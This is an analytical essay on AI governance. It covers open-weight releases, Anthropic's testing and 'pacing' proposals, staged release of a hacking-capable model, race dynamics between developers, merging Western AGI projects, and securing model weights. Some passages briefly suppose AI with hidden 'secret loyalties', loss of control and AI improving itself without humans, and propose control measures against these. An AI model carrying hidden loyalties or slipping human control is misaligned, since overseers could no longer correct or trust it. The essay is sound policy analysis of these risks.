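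The signers argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for routine work. They say competition between models, chips and cloud services then lowers costs and spreads the gains, and that customers keep control of their data and can change supplier. They do not mention coups, but on safety they concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that outsiders can't see when a closed model fails, that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure", and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'.

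They make three requests of policymakers:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to compute;
- invest in shared training materials, such as datasets and evaluation tools;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models.

The letter's signers also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. The letter doesn't require signers to publish their models, so a company could sign it and keep its best weights private.

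That may help to explain the letter's popularity. It began with 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 50 names on 28 July, and a later version has more than 270.

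Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to whoever runs the models. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks AI host or serve open models. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify are more likely to be looking for cheap AI. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if many small developers train models, none of them will be strong enough to design its own chips. Anthropic's refusal to sign also fits its interests, since it sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares. OpenAI was in the same position and signed anyway, so business models don't explain everything. Still, the number of signatories mainly shows that many companies expect to gain from open weights, which has no bearing on whether the weights are safe to publish.

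Jake Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026) asks much more of the frontier companies. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants a law requiring a company to publish the weights of any model it offers to the public, and expects this to slow development. Models for internal use and research would be exempt. That exemption would leave in place the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has, which worries Howard as well as Davidson and colleagues. It might even widen the gap, because a company that didn't want to publish its best model could keep it in-house.

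### Whoever has the chips

The most serious objection to this position came from Amodei in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, had criticised a future in which only Anthropic and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Baker runs Atreides Management, which also signed the letter, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* shows. According to TechFeed's summary, Baker sees only two ways to deal with dangerous AI, concentrating it in a few companies and politicians or spreading it as widely as possible, and he says that trusting absolute power to be kind has rarely ended well.

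Amodei called this a false choice. In a post on X, he argued that AI concentrates power by its nature because of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. In his view, open weights help a little, but they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", who are roughly the frontier laboratories again, plus perhaps the hardware companies. He would rely on fair institutions to constrain the laboratories, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do, and on tests that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

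*All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widely owned after the 1970s, but AI systems are growing and moving into larger data centres. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Gupta. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A university with 180 of those chips could run ten copies. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million at the end of 2025, enough for nearly 97,000 copies if it used them for nothing else. Publishing the weights gives both organisations the same model, but OpenAI can run almost ten thousand times as many copies.

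Countries face the same difficulty, because a government with access to open models still has to buy the hardware to run them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that most of the world is not competing for AI infrastructure and will depend on whoever wins, and that the United States has already used its control over chip exports to limit what other countries can develop.

Defenders of open weights can answer that chips are less concentrated than frontier models, because the leading laboratories use only part of the world's supply. When a model is published, owners of the remaining chips can compete to run it, so no single owner can deny a customer access. This answer will weaken if the leading laboratories' share of chips keeps growing as fast as it has.

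They can also accept Amodei's premise that compute is the bottleneck but conclude that governments should spread compute as well. The letter's signers ask for this, and Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Konwinski admits that its budget would never match those of the largest laboratories, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook.

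Amodei's objection weakens some arguments for open weights more than others. It hardly affects the arguments that a hospital could keep its AI running after a provider cuts it off or that a university could look for faults, because a few dozen chips are enough for either. It most weakens the argument that open weights would stop a small group from taking power. A group with vastly more chips could run vastly more copies, and a frontier laboratory would probably also have a better unreleased model.

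His own remedy depends on institutions following their rules. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair legal process grounded in technical facts, and that the order against Fable had not met that standard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noted that this complaint came close to the case for open weights that the company declined to sign a few weeks later. Someone with a downloaded model and enough chips can keep using it even if the government ignores its own procedures.

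## The case for setting access by tested danger

Some people would test each sufficiently capable model for the harm it could do and use the results to decide who gets access and when. Advocates of concentration and advocates of open weights, by contrast, mostly argue about frontier models as a class. Under this testing approach, a developer may publish a model's weights if the model adds little to what attackers can already do. If it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, only vetted users may have it, or perhaps nobody outside the company, until defences improve.

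### Anthropic's position on open weights

Amodei, whom Sacks accused of finding AI too powerful to distribute, holds a version of the view that access should depend on tested danger. Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in its July 2026 statement. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei argued that such a ban would address neither of the dangers that worried him most.

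Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be one that such a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that someone uses a model for a cyber or biological attack, or that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well increase this second danger, but the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, so a ban that applies to those businesses would not reduce it.

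He also wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Whether open models pose more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

Amodei agrees with much of the industry's open letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but doubts its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best.

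A pre-release test can show whether a model helps people make a virus, but not how fast a country can make and deliver vaccines. Deciding access therefore also requires estimating the state of the defences, and that estimate will be much less certain than the test result.

The testing would also have to be global, as Amodei accepts, because weights released untested in one country would be available worldwide. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons, since it has as much to fear from them as anyone.

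### From testing to pacing

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic had made that mistake with its own voluntary policies. A fixed list of requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort with things that turned out to matter very little and still omit some of the biggest risks. Amodei thinks that, given the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, there is no longer a case for waiting. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

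Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative proposal that accompanied the essay, covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research, which could make the other three worse. Developers would test their models, publish summaries of the results, and pay independent evaluators to review them. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

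The comparison with aircraft obscures a difference in the burden of proof. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator is satisfied that it is safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would have to find that a model was too dangerous before blocking its release. If the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic's rule would probably allow a release that the aviation rule would block.

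In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. Employees of frontier companies had asked for the tools to do this in July. Amodei's plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company with employee-level access, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China that left export controls in place. He still opposed a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and people would lose its benefits.

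The November essay turns these ideas into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, and could also block its training or its use inside the company.
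- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast the whole industry's models improve.

The speed limit might be a waiting period. After training a much stronger model, a company could not use it to help build the next one until the period ended. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested length as 60 to 90 days. The wait would give people time to find a flaw in the model before it could pass that flaw on to a successor.

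The June proposal dealt mainly with what customers could access. By November, Amodei also wanted to limit what a developer could do with models it had not released. Both loss of control and the hoarding of power would probably begin with this internal use.

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days and postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Stanton reports that Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough, because a single company that didn't take them could endanger everyone. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same reasoning, but Amodei would bind every developer to the same rules instead of reducing the number of developers.

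### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks replied the same day that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that leading companies shape to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and reporting are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but which don't suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. He had told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

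He also objects to the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic used to train a model. Leading models take about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so the rules could cover models trained with a hundredth as much computing power as leading models.

A second condition in Anthropic's June proposal partly answers Sacks's objection. The rules would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so a start-up with a large model and little money would be exempt. If Congress dropped that condition, the objection would be much stronger.

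Rules that bind only the leading companies could help their challengers. The leaders would have to pay for evaluators and wait two or three months before using a much stronger model in research. A smaller company would do neither and could use that time to catch up. On this view, a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to design a law that slowed only itself and its closest rivals.

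This reply has limits. A successful challenger would cross the threshold and take on the costs just as it began to threaten the leaders. Many of the small businesses that Sacks has in mind adapt open models published by others instead of training large ones themselves. If testing made large companies less willing to publish, those businesses would lose the models they build on, even though no rule applied to them.

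Raising the threshold would meet Sacks's objection but miss some dangerous models. Distillation lets a developer build a strong model with far less computing power than training from scratch, as Amodei himself stressed in July, so a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below a high threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter. A low threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. Computing power is still useful for deciding which models to test, because a developer knows it before training begins.

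In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and wants regulation, but objects that the person proposing the terms runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei partly addresses this in his November essay by asking for binding law, but the conflict of interest remains because legislators will depend heavily on the leading companies to tell them what a model can do and which tests are practical.

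### Other ways of deciding

Anthropic's proposals concern the most powerful companies. Others have worked out how tests should govern the release of weights in particular.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed tiers of openness, with developers opening a model only when there was credible evidence that the risks could be effectively mitigated. They pointed out that, without a common standard, one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Meta had released its most advanced open models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety policy. Licences were little help either, because people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the terms forbade it. Özcan and colleagues also warned against one rule for all open models, since some of the ten most downloaded text models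 on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go into more detail. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They set the threshold for release by weighing four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model and who will oversee it.
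- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools for bypassing safeguards to groups with as much money and skill as the developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do if a well-equipped group retrained it to be as dangerous as possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society could withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should face a lower limit than a closed model with the same abilities. The developer of a closed model can judge it with its safeguards and monitoring in place, but the developer of an open model has to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could make from it. A skilled team might remove the safeguards and publish the result, and then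 people with no skill could download it.

One proposal sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, but must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. The proposal would also vary scrutiny with marginal risk. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below that level would get only simple checks.

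A model that is too dangerous to publish in March could be acceptable in September if society's resilience improves. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the oldest hospital computers and the fewest security staff. Tse and colleagues compare capability with the resilience of the "receiving society" but don't settle which society should set the limit. They also ask assessors to judge all four dimensions together without giving a formula, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. They leave loss of control out of the risks that open release adds because there is no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse.

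A laboratory could pass all of these tests and still keep its weights private for commercial reasons, so setting access by tested danger limits how far capability may spread without ensuring that it spreads. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes using antitrust protection as an incentive to share. Leading American laboratories want this protection from Congress so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute would limit it to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

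| Scheme | Who judges the danger | If the model passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, and a government with power to block | The developer may release it, but need not | The government may block deployment |
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes and other experts, using shared standards | The developer may open it further | Access stays restricted |
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, with outside audits of the strongest models | The developer may publish the weights | The developer stages, restricts or suspends release |
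| Manhattan Institute | Independent evaluators | A laboratory in the safe harbor must publish it | The scheduled release waits |

The institute's trade would spread capability more reliably than the other schemes, but only to the extent that laboratories value the legal protection. It would also tempt companies that don't want to publish to make their open versions weak, and those companies might have little reason to mind if one failed.

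### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release in 2026. On 14 August, it announced that it would hold back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai had trained the model for this work by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks, it came behind only those two among the models Z.ai compared.

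Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled settings. Meanwhile, it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, report that the company then widened access and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

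The episode shows that a company can commit to open weights and still give defenders a head start. It is weaker evidence that testing controlled the outcome, because Z.ai trained the model, chose the partners, ran the evaluations and made the release decision itself. It also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing. A fixed date makes sense if the purpose is to give people time to patch their systems, but in a real test, some possible result would have to stop the release.

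Anthropic's June proposal might not have covered Z.ai. The company spent $216 million on research compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined, so it falls below both financial limits unless its budget or income has grown several times over. A size exemption that protects start-ups from large compliance costs can therefore also exempt the developer of one of the best hacking models in the world.

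### How long to wait

Two weeks may have been too short, or longer than necessary. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that publishing a model's weights today would cause 20 units of expected harm. Defenders patch their systems fast enough to halve that figure every three months. Each month of waiting costs the public one unit of benefit. If the developer waits *t* months, the total cost is:

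C(*t*) = 20 × 2^(−*t*/3) + *t*

The first month of waiting prevents about four units of harm and gives up one unit of benefit. Later months prevent less, because less harm remains. The best time to publish is when the harm prevented by waiting falls to one unit per month, equal to the benefit lost. This happens when 20 × (ln 2 ÷ 3) × 2^(−*t*/3) = 1, which is after about 6.6 months.

| Months of delay | Expected harm | Lost benefit | Total cost |
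|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 13.3 |

The total barely changes between a five-month delay and an eight-month one, so a developer doesn't need to find the perfect date. A two-week delay, like Z.ai's, would reduce the harm only from 20 units to about 18.

Now suppose that a rival publishes an equally capable model in month five. Attackers can use that model from then on, so waiting longer gains almost nothing. The rival's release ends the preparation time, the period defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. In this example, the developer has already gained nearly all the benefit of delay by then. If the rival had published after one month, expected harm would still have been about 16 units. Open-weight models have recently trailed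 closed ones by about four months, so rivals will often determine how much preparation time defenders get.

Staged release reduces what the public loses while the weights stay private, because vetted users and paying customers can already use the model through a service. Suppose that this halves the loss from waiting to half a unit a month. The best delay then rises to 9.6 months, and the lowest total loss falls from about 11 units to 7. The gain would be larger if early access also helped defenders patch faster.

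The best delay depends mostly on how quickly defences improve. If the harm halves only once a year, the best delay is two and a half months, which lowers the total of harm and lost benefit by just 0.2 units. If halving takes longer than about 14 months, no delay is worthwhile. If defences do not improve at all, the harm stays at 20 units however long the developer waits, so the only decision is whether to release the weights. At one unit of benefit a month, the model would have to stay useful for 20 months to make up for the harm.

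Software companies can patch some flaws within days, so a delay of months may be right for a model whose main danger is hacking. But Amodei fears that in biology, AI will make attacks quick while defences take years. A short staged release would achieve very little for a model that poses this danger.

These sums use the average harm. If the 20 units represent a small chance of an enormous disaster, many people would give up more benefit to avoid it than the average suggests. Nobody can yet measure these numbers for a real model, but developers can say whether they think each one is high or low, and what evidence about patching or rivals would change the date.

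### Models too dangerous to share

When a model fails its tests and is blocked from release, its developer still has it. The most dangerous models will usually be among the most capable, so a rule based on tested danger leaves the strongest AI with the fewest people. Tests of whether a model can help someone make pathogens or hack computers don't measure the risk of the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. That risk depends less on the model itself than on who else has a similar one, so blocking a release can increase the risk.

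Amodei accepts part of this. In the June essay, he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Embedded evaluators would add people who can observe how a company uses its own models, and the power to block internal use would provide a way to stop that use.

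The government would hold the veto, and in June it cut off Fable and Mythos without explaining its concern in detail. Amodei's safeguards are a defined administrative procedure, protection against political favouritism, and limits on the grounds for blocking a model. The June proposal confined those grounds to the four named risks, but the November principles add "other key national security risks", which gives officials more discretion.

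One of his proposals would spread access directly by giving anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. That right could conflict with a rule that keeps the most dangerous models from the public. Structured access might reconcile the two if a defendant could use the model for legal work through a service that refused requests about weapons. The defendant would then depend on the company that ran the service, and perhaps on the government that licensed it.

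Amodei also expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures than he now proposes. If most new frontier models began to fail their tests, case-by-case decisions would limit them to much the same small group of holders that Hendrycks and colleagues want to create by policy.

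## Whether fewer developers would mean less risk

Whether a small group of developers would be safer than a large one depends partly on how they respond to each other. The unilateralist's curse is about developers who release something dangerous by mistake. Competition may also lead developers to take risks knowingly because they fear losing to a rival.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

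*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

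A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. The cut also has a cost, because the AI is now more likely to fail. But that matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

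*s* = µ / (*en*)

Teams take full precautions if µ is at least *en*, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. Recklessness still improves its chances by as much as before. With µ and enmity both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Knowing more about the competition raises the risk. If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas to a fierce race (µ = 1, enmity 1) and a milder one (µ = 4, enmity 0.5).

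| Race | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Fierce | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Milder | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| Milder | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Five teams are slightly safer than two when teams know only their own capability. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five. But AI companies publish benchmark scores and study each other's releases, so the real race is probably closest to the last column, where extra teams always add danger.

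The result depends heavily on the assumption that the only downside of precautions is delay. Under that assumption, a team with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, so it would take every precaution and never cause a disaster. A real monopolist could still misunderstand its own AI or use it to seize power. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out customers, courts and regulators, any of whom might punish a careless team.

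In the model, reducing the enmity between teams also lowers the risk. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

### What competition has done to safety so far

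Anthropic tried to use competition to improve safety. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and called this a "race to the top".

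Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law.

But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. One executive's reason, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

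Besides competition, Anthropic cited its findings that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that the US government cared more about competitiveness than safety. A company may also prefer to blame its rivals for a decision that suits its own business, but Anthropic's competitors made similar choices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did.

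A panel for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, graded nine AI companies harshly. The best overall marks were a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Six of the nine companies got an F on existential safety, which concerns AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.

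Five companies did publish or update fuller safety frameworks, but they did so as American and European legal deadlines approached, so regulation explains the improvement at least as well as competition does. Overall, companies copied the measures that took little time and gave up the promise that could have made them lose the race, which is roughly what the race model predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic were exceptions. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic postponed its next training run, but neither company stopped altogether.

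The grades don't show that having fewer developers would be safer. The three companies that failed overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, ranked well below the three leaders. A merger of the leaders would leave the three failing companies in business unless the law also shut them down, and two of them are outside the United States.

Having more developers also means more attempts to make AI safe. If five laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of finding a reliable method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. But the extra attempts reduce risk only if the successful laboratory shares its method and the others adopt it before one of their systems does irreversible harm.

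### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the coup scenarios described earlier. They call it a rough research note. Their best guess is that one project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but they think nobody should be confident either way.

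A single project would end the commercial race among Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit would be smaller than it might seem, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could regulate several companies instead. Amodei's proposals for pacing the whole industry are an example of such regulation. Competing companies also have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

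Hadshar and Davidson worry most about losing those rivals. Competing laboratories have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in one another's AI and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, which spreads access. A sole project could keep its best model to itself, and it would probably work so closely with the US government that neither could act as a check on the other.

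Good design could reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only the first, largest round of training and safety tests, then shares models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But these rules would be a matter of policy, and a project with enormous power might ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

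Another proposal would limit the leader's advantage without merging any projects. The law could require the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. This would keep competitors close behind, but it would also give thieves more places to steal powerful weights from.

### Whether a merger would slow the race with China

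Supporters of a merger can argue that it would reduce the pressure to race with China. Pooling chips would give the United States a longer lead, so it could pause to check its work without falling behind.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's supply was quadrupling each year, so pooling these chips would have given the merged project about as much computing power as OpenAI could otherwise have expected eleven months later. That is a substantial lead, but a merger can provide it only once. The merger would probably bring progress forward by less than eleven months, since extra chips don't replace good ideas and, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, a bigger project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative.

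China could respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began improving itself very quickly, a government-led project could gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. Countries outside the project might then steal weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes to prevent that. The note recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

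In the race model, when all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. A merger that doubled the American lead could make the leader up to twice as careful if relations with China stayed the same. If enmity also doubled, the leader would be no more careful than before. If China matched the merger, the lead would not grow.

A longer lead also makes a pause possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will choose one. A government that justified a merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that the winning project should now stop. The claim that a merger would slow the race is therefore weak unless the merger comes with an agreement, or at least credible reassurances to China.

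### Guarding the weights

A merger might also make models harder to steal. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels based on which attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
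| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, developers would keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when a model was in use, and guards would supervise everyone with access. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

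One site has a security advantage over several, because a thief with several targets needs to succeed at only one. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing a comparable model from each of four companies, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of stealing at least one is 59%. A single project would be safer even if its more valuable model led the attackers to try so hard that their chance of success doubled to 40%.

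Better security at all four companies could be just as effective, however. If it cut the chance of theft from each to 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 19%, less than half the risk at the heavily attacked single site. The choice then depends on whether governments can protect several companies or only one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support. Companies also have little reason to pay for the rest, because each extra layer costs more while most of the benefit goes to society. This supports public funding and compulsory standards, which several companies could share. Work on a common standard has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier laboratories and government partners, starts with buildings and hardware because those take years to plan.

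Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but it won't promise to meet that level if its competitors don't. Expensive security therefore faces the same competitive pressure as the promise to pause.

Merging developers would not remove the conflict between security and access. Customers need some way to reach the model, but RAND did not think off-the-shelf tools and standard industry methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Physical security also cannot protect ideas. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), someone can give away some valuable research methods in a brief conversation. If a merged project let all its researchers see the best ideas from every former company, one disloyal employee could reveal more than before.

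Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could secure several projects, but they list this among the points on which they could be wrong. Regulation might also fail to restrain competing companies, or China might have too few chips to respond to a merger. It also matters that they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do. If a merger would cut that risk by a fifth, the reduction would be two percentage points for someone who starts at 10% and ten for someone who starts at 50%. The second person could reasonably accept a much larger risk of dictatorship in return.

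They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. A well-supervised monopoly could be safer than a badly regulated industry, and the reverse is equally possible. Running either one well requires a competent government, so a country that can't regulate five companies may not be able to control one either.

### Stopping everyone

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think that nobody should build superintelligence, which makes the number of companies trying a secondary question. Their bill, announced on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Sanders rejected leaving humanity's future to "a handful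 of Big Tech oligarchs", but he would not fix that by giving more people the same technology. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear and that its full text was not yet public.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover more than its name suggests, because it defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might decide that some models already on sale qualify. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

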